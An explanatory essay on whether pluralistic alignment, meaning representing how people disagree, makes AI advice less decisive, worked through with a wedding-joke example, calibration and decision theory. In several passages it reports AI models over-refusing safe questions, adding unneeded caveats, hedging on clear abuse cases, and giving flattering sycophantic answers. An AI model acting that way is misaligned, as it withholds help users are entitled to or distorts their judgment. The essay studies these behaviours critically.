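# Whether representing human disagreement makes an AI model's answers less decisive and less useful

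## What it means to represent disagreement and to answer decisively

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask such models for advice as well as facts, and they disagree about many of the questions they ask, such as what is fair, rude, safe enough or funny. A model can reproduce that disagreement, describe it, or leave it out and give a single answer. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that serve people with differing values, still dispute whether representing the disagreement makes a model a worse adviser.

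Suppose a best man asks a model whether to keep a risky joke in his wedding speech. Of the 100 guests, 70 would find the joke fine and 30 would take offence. This split is the *spread of judgment*, which is how a named group's answers to one question divide. The group has to be named because a national survey about wedding humour might give a different split. The best man has to decide whether to tell the joke, which is a different question from whether the guests would find it fine, so the split doesn't settle it. If the 30 include the bride's parents, he could sensibly cut a joke that most guests would find fine.

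The same knowledge about the guests can come out in very different answers.

| Kind of answer | What it does | An example for the joke |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | Recommends or asserts one option | "Cut it." |
| Hedged | Uses wording that shows the speaker is unsure | "It might be all right, but it's hard to tell." |
| Balanced | Sets out more than one view without choosing | "Some guests will laugh and others will find it cruel." |
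| Majority verdict | Gives the most common judgment and omits the size of the minority | "Your guests would find it fine." |

Answering decisively means committing to an answer. A majority verdict is usually decisive in this sense, but it reports what most people think, which may differ from what the user should do.

### Uncertainty, disagreement and vagueness

A model with no information about the guests might be unsure whether 10 or 60 of them would object. This is uncertainty about a fact, and better information, such as asking the guests, would reduce it. Disagreement is between the guests themselves, so no amount of information reduces it. A model with a reliable poll of all 100 could be certain that they are split.

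Vagueness is a property of wording. "Some people may not love it" could describe three objectors or 60, and a model might write that sentence whether or not it has the full poll results. Questions can also be vague. For example, "Is this joke OK?" doesn't specify who will hear the joke.

Researchers who study model confidence make similar distinctions. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variability in the task itself. A model can know the answer and still give varied valid responses. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) divides the sources of uncertainty into missing knowledge, several valid answers, and an unclear question. A model should look up the answer or abstain when it lacks knowledge, simply answer when several answers are valid, and ask the user what they meant when the question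 is unclear.

Its experiment tested 16 methods of scoring a model's confidence on 539 questions, each in three matched versions. All 16 became worse at flagging wrong answers when a question had several valid answers. The method that asks the model to state its own confidence had the largest drop, from 0.611 to 0.262 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The parallel with the wedding is only partial, because the questions, such as "name one of the two factions in the English Civil War", didn't involve people disagreeing.

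*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) examines how calibration, the standard check on a model's confidence, works when people actually disagree. When a calibrated model gives answers with 90% confidence, 90% of them are right. Where people disagree, researchers commonly count the majority's choice as the right answer. If a model matches the wedding guests' opinions exactly and puts 70% on "fine", its top answer counts as right because it matches the majority. Over many cases like this, the model would be right every time at 70% confidence, and the check would show a 30-point error. To pass, the model would have to put 100% on "fine", which would misrepresent the guests' opinions.

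Baan and colleagues confirmed the problem on a set of contested sentence pairs, where 100 people had judged how the two sentences in each pair relate. An oracle that output the exact share of people who chose each answer had a calibration error of 0.25. An ordinary trained classifier had a lower, and therefore better, error of 0.14, even though its top answer matched the majority only 74% of the time.

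So a bare "70%" from a model can mean either 70% confidence that the guests would approve or confidence that 70% of them would.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed three definitions of what it means for a model to represent a range of human views, and Wu and Bodhwani (2026) kept all three in their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Sorensen and colleagues first distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. A correct answer is one that somebody can conclusively verify, or that an overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would accept. A reasonable answer is supported by suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or by a significant part of the population. "Keep the joke" and "cut the joke" are both reasonable answers, but neither is correct in this sense.

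**Distributional pluralism** means that a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If that population is the best man's guests, and 100 people separately ask the model his question, about 70 would get "it's fine" and about 30 would get "it's offensive". Each answer could be blunt, but the best man, who asks only once, would have a 30% chance of getting the minority's view, with no sign that anyone disagrees. Sorensen and colleagues see the main use of distributional pluralism in simulating populations, for example to test a survey before paying for it. They warn against it where a model's behaviour needs tight control, as in customer support.

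**Overton pluralism** means that a single response covers the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas a public finds acceptable at a given time. For the joke, the response would explain why many guests would laugh and why others would be hurt. The definition doesn't require percentages, which risks false balance. If 99 guests approved and one objected, giving each side equal space would mislead. Sorensen and colleagues suggest reporting how much support each answer has.

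**Steerable pluralism** is a model's ability to answer faithfully from a particular point of view on request. For example, it might answer "I'd be mortified" when asked how the bride's grandmother would take the joke, and the opposite when asked about the groom's old flatmates. Both answers are decisive, but they may rely on stereotypes, since the actual grandmother may like dirty jokes. Wu and Bodhwani make the general point that it proves little if a model's answer changes with the requested viewpoint. Somebody has to check the new answer against independent evidence of what those people think.

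A model need not have all three properties, and Sorensen and colleagues note that some may conflict. No single guest would give a response that covers both reactions, so a model that always covers both fails the distributional test.

### Sampling from a spread and describing it

We can get a spread of answers from a model by sampling many answers or by reading the probability it assigns to each option. We can also ask the model to describe the spread, which might produce a statement such as "about 70 in 100 would find it fine".

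Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, used a biased coin to show that the probabilities a model assigns to its next word can differ greatly from the distribution it can express in text. They told a model the coin's chance of landing heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probability it assigned to "H" was far from the figure in the prompt. Its answers were much closer when they asked for the odds in words or for 30 flips written out in a row.

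The next tests used opinion surveys and people's interest in books. The error measure was total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. GPT-4's average error was 0.229 when it stated percentages, 0.278 when it wrote out sets of 30 answers, and 0.550 when measured from its answer probabilities. Assuming that every option was equally popular gave an error of 0.363, so GPT-4's answer probabilities were less accurate than a baseline that uses no information about people.

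GPT-4 is an old model, but the gap has persisted in newer work. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared the two methods on nine behavioural-science tasks and found that stated spreads were generally more accurate than simulated ones. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) had three openly downloadable models answer World Values Survey questions as a typical member of a given country. On 37% of the questions, the option to which a model assigned the highest percentage was not the one it was most likely to choose. The stated spreads were slightly too even. Entropy, a measure of evenness, averaged 0.77 for the real populations, 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated spreads, and 0.17 to 0.51 for the answer probabilities.

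This is fairly good news for the best man, who can use a description, but worse for anyone who wants to simulate the 100 guests one at a time. It also means that a model's good score on stated percentages is weak evidence about which answer it will give when someone asks it what to do.

### Measuring the match

A common measure of the gap between a model's spread and a human one is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Call the model's spread P and the guests' spread Q, and let M be the average of the two. The formula is:

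JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖M), is a sum over the options. Each option contributes its probability in P multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in P to its probability in M.

Suppose the model answers "fine" 99% of the time. Then P is (0.99, 0.01), Q is (0.70, 0.30) and M is (0.845, 0.155). With logarithms to base 2:

- KL(P‖M) = 0.99 × log₂(0.99/0.845) + 0.01 × log₂(0.01/0.155) ≈ 0.187
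- KL(Q‖M) = 0.70 × log₂(0.70/0.845) + 0.30 × log₂(0.30/0.155) ≈ 0.096
- JS(P, Q) ≈ ½ × 0.187 + ½ × 0.096 ≈ 0.141

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical spreads to 1 for spreads with no overlap. A model that answered "fine" 60% of the time would score about 0.008, a far closer match. Many papers, including Sorensen and colleagues', instead report the square root, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.376 in the earlier example. A divergence from one paper therefore can't be compared directly with a distance from another.

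A model with a low score can still make serious errors. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose an option. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages matches the overall 50/50 split exactly but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

The divergence also does not apply to Overton pluralism, where the target is a set of views without frequencies. Wu and Bodhwani instead measure coverage, the share of the views people hold that the response includes, and validity, the share of the views in the response that people hold. A response that gave both of the guests' reactions and invented a third would have full coverage and a validity of two thirds.

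### From text predictor to assistant

Developers start from a *pretrained model*, which has learned only to predict text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with executive orders and calendar facts. Tülu 3, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic method for this further training. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the researchers used the rankings to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a single number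 that is higher if the contractors would probably prefer it. Finally, the researchers adjusted the language model so that its answers scored higher. The result is an *instruction-tuned model*. Lambert notes that developers now combine this method with other stages, such as practice on problems with checkable answers.

In Ouyang and colleagues' formula, the difference between the reward model's scores for two answers represents the log odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 70 of 100 raters preferred "keep it" to "cut it", the difference would be ln(70/30), or about 0.85, so the scores still reflect the split. The last training step then pushes the model towards always giving the higher-scoring answer, whereas a model that matched the raters would give it 70 times in 100. Only a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model limits this push, which is one plausible reason why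 instruction tuning tends to narrow a model's answers. Disagreement among raters is not rare, as Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

### Three senses of "helpful"

Researchers measure helpfulness in at least three ways, and a good deal of the dispute comes from sliding between them.

*Approval* is whether people like the answer. Ouyang and colleagues used it as their main measure, though they acknowledge that the raters were contractors, not the people who had made the requests. *Decision quality* is whether the user chooses better with the answer than without it. For the best man, this might mean still standing by his choice the next morning, once he knows how the guests reacted. A related measure is *appropriate reliance*, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Task success* is how often the model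 gets the right answer where one exists, as in arithmetic or medical diagnosis. The joke has no right answer, so task success is relevant here only because training a model to reflect disagreement might damage its other abilities.

Accuracy, user satisfaction and the quality of users' work do not always improve together. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different standing instructions, some to put accuracy first and others to agree with the user. When a simulated user pushed back on its answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions. Yet people who worked with the accuracy-first version found it less satisfying and less respectful. In a writing task, there was no detectable difference between versions in the quality of people's final emails, though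 a study of 198 writers across four versions could have missed a small difference.

People's approval of an answer is a poor guide to whether it helps or harms their decisions. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated flattering answers 9% higher in quality, even though such answers could worsen their judgment. But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a measurably flattering model still made people more accurate on average where there was a right answer.

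A model can also perform well on a task without helping its users do better. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), 1,298 participants worked through medical scenarios. Those who used a language model were no better than the control group at choosing the appropriate care, although the models did well on their own. The revised text of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises the study.

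There are three main views on how representing disagreement affects helpfulness. The first is that the two aims conflict, because anything an answer does to reflect the 30 guests leaves the best man with less guidance. The second is that a model can do both, since it can report that 30 guests would take offence and still tell him to cut the joke. The third is that the effect depends on the question and the user, so a split that would help the best man decide might only get in the way of someone who wants a quick answer to a low-stakes question.

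## The case that representing disagreement makes answers less useful

One argument that the two aims conflict is that a model that represents disagreement can agree with people less often than one that always gives the majority answer. Suppose again that 70 of the 100 wedding guests would call the joke fine and 30 would call it offensive, and we compare the model's answer with that of a guest picked at random. A model with distributional pluralism answers "fine" 70% of the time and "offensive" 30% of the time. The model and the guest both say "fine" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both say "offensive" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they agree 58% of the time. A model that always answers "fine" agrees with the guest 70% of the time.

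Psychologists call the first strategy probability matching and the second maximising. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* illustrates them with two buttons, one that pays out on 70% of trials and one that pays out on 30%. A player who presses the buttons in those proportions wins 58% of the time, while one who always presses the better button wins 70%. Koehler and James say that matching violates stochastic dominance, a basic principle of rational choice which holds that a higher chance of a prize is better than a lower chance of the same prize. Each time matchers press the worse button, they take a 30% chance of winning when they could have had a 70% chance.

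### The general proof

The result holds for any number of options. Let p₁, p₂, …, pₖ be the shares of people who choose each option, and let q₁, q₂, …, qₖ be the probabilities with which the model gives each answer. The chance that the model agrees with a randomly chosen person is:

Agreement = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₖpₖ

Let m be the largest of the shares. Replacing every p in the sum with m cannot make the sum smaller, so agreement is at most m(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₖ), which equals m because the q's add up to 1. Maximising, which means always giving the most common answer, scores exactly m, the highest possible score. Matching sets each q equal to its p and scores p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ². This equals m only if every answer that anyone gives is equally popular, as in a 50/50 split or when everyone agrees.

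With two options, matching lowers agreement by (2m − 1)(1 − m), where m is the majority's share. The loss is 12 percentage points for a 70/30 split, close to the maximum of 12.5 points at 75/25, and only about 1 point at 99/1. The loss can be larger with more options. If 50 of the 100 guests want the same song for the first dance and the other 50 each want a different one, always naming the favourite agrees with a random guest 50% of the time, while matching agrees 25.5% of the time.

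Agreement is a crude way to score advice to the best man, because an offended guest may matter more than an amused one. But the proof works for any score that gives each answer a fixed average value. Suppose the joke earns 1 point for each guest who laughs, loses 4 for each who takes offence, and scores 0 if he cuts it. "Keep it" then averages 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 per guest, so "cut it" is the better advice. A model that says "keep it" 70% of the time and "cut it" otherwise averages −0.35, which is worse than always saying "cut it". Some single answer always does at least as well as any mixture, but it may not be the majority's answer. The arithmetic is therefore a better argument against sampling than for majority verdicts.

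The proof also assumes that the model has to pick an answer. *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks* presents matching and maximising as two policies for situations that require a choice, and points out that sometimes we only want to note a probability. A model that writes "about 70 in 100 guests would find it fine" has reported a probability without picking an answer, so the 58% doesn't apply to it. The proof doesn't cover simulating the guests either, where a model that always answered "fine" would lose all 30 objections.

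### Different answers on different days

The figure of 58% is also the chance that a sampling model gives the same answer twice. If the best man asks twice about the same joke and the same guests, he has a 42% chance of getting different answers. If he wants permission to tell the joke, he has a 91% chance of getting it within two tries. The argument from consistency is that users have no reason to follow advice that changes arbitrarily. A sampling model could also be unfair. If a teacher used one to decide whether borderline essays should pass, two equally good essays could get different results, and the teacher could not explain the difference to the student who failed.

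The argument assumes that the model samples a new view for each answer. A model that describes the disagreement instead can give the same answer every day. Sorensen and colleagues (2024) complain that language models often give advice confidently but inconsistently, and they use this to argue for Overton pluralism, which makes the user consider several judgments. So someone who cares about consistency has good reason to reject sampling, but could still accept a balanced answer.

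Consistency also has a drawback that the argument omits. If the same people are in the minority on many questions, a model that always gives the majority's answer will leave out their answer each time.

### Whether one model can do both jobs

A model has only one set of probabilities over its possible answers to a given prompt. It can't both put 70% on "fine" to match the split among the guests and put nearly 100% on "fine" to agree with a random guest as often as possible.

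In a footnote to *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) suggest that giving the best single chat answer may be "so fundamentally in tension" with their aims that developers need separate models. Those aims include matching the spread of responses in a population, covering the range of valid answers and adapting to examples in the prompt. They developed a way of training models to match varied human responses, partly because they found that ordinary instruction tuning can damage that ability. Their conclusion lists combining the strengths of the two kinds of model as future work. If separate models are needed, developers could pick the right one for each use or combine the models' strengths when answering.

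The paper presents this as a possibility, not a finding. The simple version of the conflict also disappears if the prompt makes clear which job the user wants done. "Answer as one of the guests might" and "tell me what to do" are different prompts, and one model can have different probabilities for each. Separate models would be necessary only if training for one job damaged the other even when the prompts differ, and the arithmetic can't show whether that happens.

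### Handing the work back

A different objection applies to a model that describes the disagreement, which is that it doesn't help the user decide. If the best man gets a balanced answer, he reads that some guests would laugh and others would be hurt, which he may well have known already. He wanted help weighing the two reactions, and he still has to do that himself.

Some users have complained that AI models' answers are indecisive. Westenberg, in *AI indecision is a recursive trap*, describes asking a model to choose between two paths. It lays out the considerations on each side, perhaps a little firmly if the model is recent. If the user keeps asking, it offers a balance and then lists what would reverse its recommendation. Someone who wanted a push instead gets "an oracle that hands the tie-breaking back to you with every prompt". Westenberg attributes this to developers training models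 to analyse, respect the user's autonomy, and avoid confident statements that might mislead. Reece (2026) quoted the passage on a blog and reported noticing the same thing. Two bloggers' accounts don't show how common the problem is, and part of what Westenberg describes comes from asking again after the model has already answered.

Many models avoid choosing when the format of a question lets them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models on questions about their stated preferences and allowed them to answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of picking a side. The share of these neutral answers ranged from 48% to 100% across models. But ordinary requests for advice don't list neutral options, so models might give neutral answers more or less often in normal conversation.

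Developers also hear complaints about caution. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), a release announcement, reported feedback that the previous version sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, or came across as overly cautious or preachy. The new version was meant to have fewer dead ends and unnecessary caveats. In one example, a user asks for help with trajectory calculations for long-distance archery, and the older model begins with a long explanation of what it can't help with. This supports the effort argument less than it might seem to, because the complaints are about refusals and safety warnings, and someone annoyed by those might still want to know that 30 guests would take offence.

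The effort argument works only if the answer stops at the list of views and weighing them takes the user more effort than it's worth. The second condition often fails when the user knows things that the model doesn't. Spending five minutes working out who the 30 guests are could help the best man more than any recommendation. The argument is much more plausible for a choice between two similar fonts for the place cards, where almost any answer would do.

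### What people want from an adviser

Another argument is that an adviser's job is to give a judgment. If the best man asks a friend whether to tell the joke and the friend replies that opinions differ, the friend has avoided the question.

People do ask models for judgments. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort prompts from two public collections of real conversations. Among the subjective, personal prompts, it separated requests for a verdict, such as "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?", from requests for perspectives or relevant factors. More than 90% of prompts from people trying to understand a situation or judge whether something was right asked for a verdict, compared with only about 45% from people choosing what to do. The rest of that second group asked for things like options or possible approaches. So the role argument is least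 supported on questions like the best man's, where somebody has to act.

The wording of a prompt is also imperfect evidence of what the user wants. Someone who asks "Am I being unreasonable?" may be happy to hear two sides. People may also want verdicts they would be better off without. Cheng and colleagues worry that relying on models for verdicts could weaken people's ability to judge for themselves, and that many people's decisions could become more alike if they all defer to the same few systems. In another part of the study, 52 people ran their chat histories through an analysis tool. They had underestimated how often they relied on models for verdicts, and many were dissatisfied and planned to do it less.

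van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, gives a fuller account of what is missing when an adviser won't commit. On this account, advice does more than describe a situation, because it also gives the person permission to act. People in bad relationships often know that they "deserve better" and need somebody to tell them that they can leave. van Nuenen compared four inexpensive models, since overtaken by newer ones, with the top-voted replies to 11,565 posts on a Reddit forum for relationship advice. One post described a partner who tracked the writer's location and restricted her friendships. The top reply began "This is textbook abuse. Leave." A model asked whether she had tried having an open conversation about how his behaviour made her feel.

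The difference was largest where the forum was most united. On 153 posts, at least 70% of the substantial, well-rated comments used language that favoured leaving. The top replies to these posts scored 0.87 on a word-based measure of how strongly advice leaned towards leaving, while the models scored between 0.34 and 0.57. Doubt about whether the situation was harmful doesn't seem to explain the models' caution. On 891 posts that all four models had classified as involving harm, they averaged 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the forum.

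van Nuenen doesn't treat the forum as a standard of good advice, since its voting system rewards bluntness and certainty. But suppose that the models really were too timid. Representing disagreement still wouldn't be the cause, because these were the posts with the least disagreement. A model that reflected the commenters' views faithfully would have told more of these people to leave. The study is good evidence that assistants can hedge too much, and poor evidence that pluralism makes them do it.

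The role argument works only if an adviser who describes the disagreement has to stop there. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes draft rules that describe the model as an adviser and "not a decision-maker", but still tell it to give a recommendation if the user asks for one and has provided enough context.

### When the question doesn't settle the answer

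The most ambitious version of the case says that the conflict is built into certain questions. Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, gives the example of two students competing for a scholarship. Student A has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need. Student B has an average of 8.7 and severe need. The prompt asks who should get the money but doesn't specify how much grades and need should count, so the facts are compatible with either answer. Venugopal calls such a prompt semantically underdetermined and conjectures that no answer to it can have all three of these properties:

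- **Strong correctness:** the answer follows logically from the information in the prompt.
- **Strict non-bias:** the answer doesn't favour one option unless that information justifies it.
- **Decisive utility:** the answer names a concrete choice.

"Give it to A" is decisive, but it assumes that grades come first, which the user never said. If the model instead replies "I need to know your criteria", it is correct and unbiased, but the user still has no recommendation.

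The formal result is less impressive than it looks because the conflict comes directly from a very strict definition of correctness. If neither "A" nor "B" follows from the prompt, no decisive answer can be strongly correct, whatever we think about bias. Most ordinary advice would fail this standard. For example, few people would call a friend's restaurant recommendation incorrect just because it didn't follow logically from the question.

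If 70% of a scholarship committee would choose A, that split doesn't settle who should get the scholarship, as with the wedding guests. A model that answers "give it to A" because of the 70% has decided for the user that the majority should prevail. Neutral-sounding answers can also make a judgment for the user. Venugopal points out that "both options are equally good" is a claim the prompt doesn't support.

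As a compromise, Venugopal suggests choosing A if the scholarship is for academic merit and B if it's for financial need. This makes clear that the rule is missing, and it's all that a user who knows the scholarship's purpose needs, but it doesn't help a user who came to the model because they couldn't decide between merit and need.

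## The case that a model can represent disagreement and still commit

Estimating how people divide and choosing what to do about it are separate tasks. A model can be certain that 70 of 100 wedding guests would be fine with a joke in the best man's speech and still advise him to cut it. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, combines the estimate with the value of each outcome to reach a choice. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same risk justifies different actions when the stakes differ. If so, a model can commit to an answer without giving up an accurate estimate of how the guests divide, and that estimate may help it choose the right answer.

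### Working out the advice

Keep the earlier scoring, but suppose that a guest who takes offence now costs 5 points instead of 4. The average value of telling the joke, per guest, depends on the split:

- At 70/30, it is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8, so the best man should cut it.
- At 95/5, it is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.95 − 0.25 = +0.70, so he should keep it.

To find where the advice changes, let p be the share of guests who would find the joke fine. Telling it is worth p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5. This is positive when p is above 5/6, or about 83.3%, so he should keep the joke if at least 84 of the 100 guests would find it fine. More generally, if offending a guest is L times as bad as amusing one is good, the threshold is L/(L + 1). Yamin and colleagues derive the same rule from how bad two mistakes are, which here are telling the joke to someone it offends (5) and withholding it from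 someone who would have laughed (1).

The majority verdict is "fine" at both 70/30 and 95/5, so it omits the size of the majority, which the best man needs to make his choice. If he treats the verdict as permission, he will choose wrongly whenever between 51 and 83 guests approve. He would also be assuming that offending one guest is exactly as bad as amusing another is good, because the formula gives a threshold of 50% only when L is 1.

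Sometimes even the percentages leave out too much, and the model also has to represent who disagrees to give good advice. Suppose the five objectors in the 95/5 case include the bride's parents, and offending either parent subtracts 50 points. The total is then 95 − (3 × 5) − (2 × 50) = −20, so he should cut the joke after all.

### Users who want different things

Users also differ in how much they mind giving offence.

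| How bad an offended guest is, compared with how good an amused one is | Approval needed to keep the joke | Advice at 70/30 | Advice at 95/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | Over 50% | Keep | Keep |
| 2 times | Over 66.7% | Keep | Keep |
| 5 times | Over 83.3% | Cut | Keep |
| 20 times | Over 95.2% | Cut | Cut |

No single recommendation suits everyone who faces the 70/30 crowd, but all of them can use the figure.

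*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) argues that a scientist's single verdict on a hypothesis may not suit everyone who acts on it. Suppose tests on a sample give some probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough to justify inoculating monkeys but too low to justify inoculating children. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the declaration will be wrong for either the monkeys' vet or the children's physician. Adopting the strictest user's standard doesn't help, because it is wrong for everyone less strict. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist can either give both of them the probability and let each decide, or make a separate decision for each.

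Computer scientists have since built on the first option. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, note that the same estimate of someone's risk of infection might inform both whether they should go for a stroll and whether they should go to work in a nursing home. They propose training a predictor once and considering how bad each kind of mistake would be only when somebody has to act. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, study a forecaster who doesn't know what users want. If the forecasts are well calibrated, in the long run every user who acts rationally on them does at least about as well, on average, as someone who knew only the event's overall frequency. Optimising forecasts for one scoring rule doesn't guarantee this for all users.

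*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes a similar point about how researchers test models. It proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t). With t at 5/6, a mistake loses 5 points, which gives the same payoffs as the joke. If the instructions don't state the threshold, no single model is best for every threshold unless it is always right. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) likewise criticises earlier training methods for building one fixed attitude to risk into the model for all users. Both papers concern questions with right answers, but the arithmetic applies to the joke because the share of guests who approve is also the chance that a randomly chosen guest does.

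The argument from different values is weaker for a chatbot than for Jeffrey's scientist, because a chatbot talks to one user at a time. It can ask the user how much offence matters and then give a single recommendation. The model still needs a good estimate of how opinion is split, but the user may not need to see it.

A rough idea of the user's values is often enough. At 95/5, "keep it" is right unless an offended guest is at least 19 times as bad as an amused one is good. At 70/30, "cut it" is right if the ratio is above 7/3, or about 2.3. This partly answers Venugopal's scholarship example, where the prompt didn't indicate how to weigh grades against need. A best man who calls his own joke risky has suggested that he worries about giving offence. But if the ratio could plausibly fall on either side of the threshold, the model has to ask or state its assumption.

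Jeffrey also took seriously an objection from the philosopher Richard Rudner, who argued that stating a probability means accepting a hypothesis about its value. A model that reports "90 in 100" likewise commits to an estimate. If the true figure is 80, a best man who relies on the estimate will keep a joke he should have cut.

### Whether models keep estimates and choices apart

All this assumes that a model can form an estimate and then act on it. The best evidence comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the bluffing game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each case, some to get an estimate of how likely something was and others to get a decision, often with a stated threshold, costs or betting odds.

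For the most capable models, a single inferred number per case predicted the answers to the different prompts well. Smolin and Wilder also worked out the probability at which models switched from one action to the other. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they plotted, came closest to the threshold that the instructions implied. Weaker models' thresholds shifted with the wording; for example, they were often higher when the prompt described the same choice as a bet.

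Two other studies point the same way. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models made approximately rational decisions given the chances of success they reported. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found that in medical diagnosis tasks, models' stated probabilities often left out some of what influenced their choices, although the gaps were small for the strongest models.

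Small models are much less reliable. Yamin and colleagues tested six of them on cases such as whether a student would drop out of university. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same response. Their probabilities also changed when the prompt mentioned payoffs, even though the evidence was the same. In the wedding example, the same mistake would be to lower the estimate of how many guests would laugh because offending the rest would have bad consequences.

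Training corrected much of the models' trouble applying the payoffs. The researchers trained each model on its own earlier estimates, paired with the action that followed from them. After training with written-out reasoning, three of the six models misapplied the payoffs on fewer than 2% of items described in familiar ways. They made more mistakes when the payoffs were presented in an unfamiliar form.

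In another test, the researchers sometimes removed one or both costs, so that no action was justified. Without training or step-by-step reasoning, the models correctly identified what was missing, if anything, on 11% to 43% of items. Training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%. But models trained to check for missing costs and decide in one response made worse decisions than models trained only to decide. For five of the six models, the most accurate system used one trained version to check the question and another to make the choice. This partly supports Sorensen, Newman and colleagues' suggestion that developers may need separate models, though the models in this test were small and did a different pair of jobs.

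These experiments show that the strongest models can generally hold an estimate steady while the payoffs change, which is the ability the argument depends on. The estimates concern uncertain events, however, so the experiments don't show that a model can estimate how people divide.

### Why extra information can't hurt an ideal reader

A theorem about free information gives a reason to tell the best man about the split even if the model's recommendation is good. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967, which Skyrms sets out and examines in *The Value of Knowledge*. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024) identifies another forerunner from 1931 in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

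Suppose the best man hears only that most guests would find the joke fine, and he thinks 70/30 and 95/5 splits are equally likely. Telling the joke would then average (−0.8 + 0.7)/2 = −0.05 per guest, so he cuts it and scores 0. If he learns the split before deciding, he cuts the joke at 70/30 and keeps it at 95/5. That averages (0 + 0.7)/2 = 0.35 per guest, or 35 points for the whole wedding.

For the general proof, let P(k) be the probability of learning result k, and let V(a, k) be the expected value of act a given that result. Then:

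Σₖ P(k) × maxₐ V(a, k) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ P(k) × V(a, k)

On the left, the person picks the best act for each result, while on the right they pick one act for all results. The left-hand choice is at least as good for every k, so it's also at least as good on average. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can give each state the tax system that works best there. Such a government will do at least as well, by its own measure, as one that has to use the same system everywhere. According to Skyrms, the information is worth nothing only if every result would lead to the same act or the person already knows the result.

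David Blackwell extends the idea to comparisons between two sources of information, calling one more informative than the other if it allows at least the same range of outcomes in every decision problem. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that this is equivalent to being able to produce the poorer signal from the richer one, adding random noise if necessary. A reader can derive "most would find it fine" from "70 in 100 would find it fine", but not the reverse. So an ideal reader does at least as well with the split as with the majority verdict, whatever their payoffs. Adding the split to a recommendation can't hurt such a reader either, since they can ignore it.

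### Where real readers differ from the ideal one

The theorem assumes that the information is free, and Ahmed and Salow stress that this means giving up no time or opportunities as well as no money. This is never true for real readers, because reading takes time. Economists call the resulting problem "rational inattention", and Chicago Booth Review's *How Much Information Is Too Much?* (2025) describes it as having to choose what to ignore. Guan's *Experimental Studies on Information Economics* (2024) reports experiments, run with Ryan Oprea and Sevgi Yuksel, in which people strongly wanted information that could improve a choice but avoided information that couldn't, apparently because it took effort to process.

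Telling the reader how opinion is split is therefore worthwhile only if it could improve their decision enough to justify the time it takes to read. A best man preparing his speech can read "30 of your guests would take offence" in a few seconds, and it could keep him from offending them.

Another assumption is that the reader updates their beliefs correctly, then chooses the best act, and knows in advance that they will do both. Real readers often don't meet this assumption either. Ahmed and Salow mention wishful thinking, forgetting, and taking a signal at face value. Taking a signal at face value is a particular danger with a model's estimate, which a reader might mistake for a poll.

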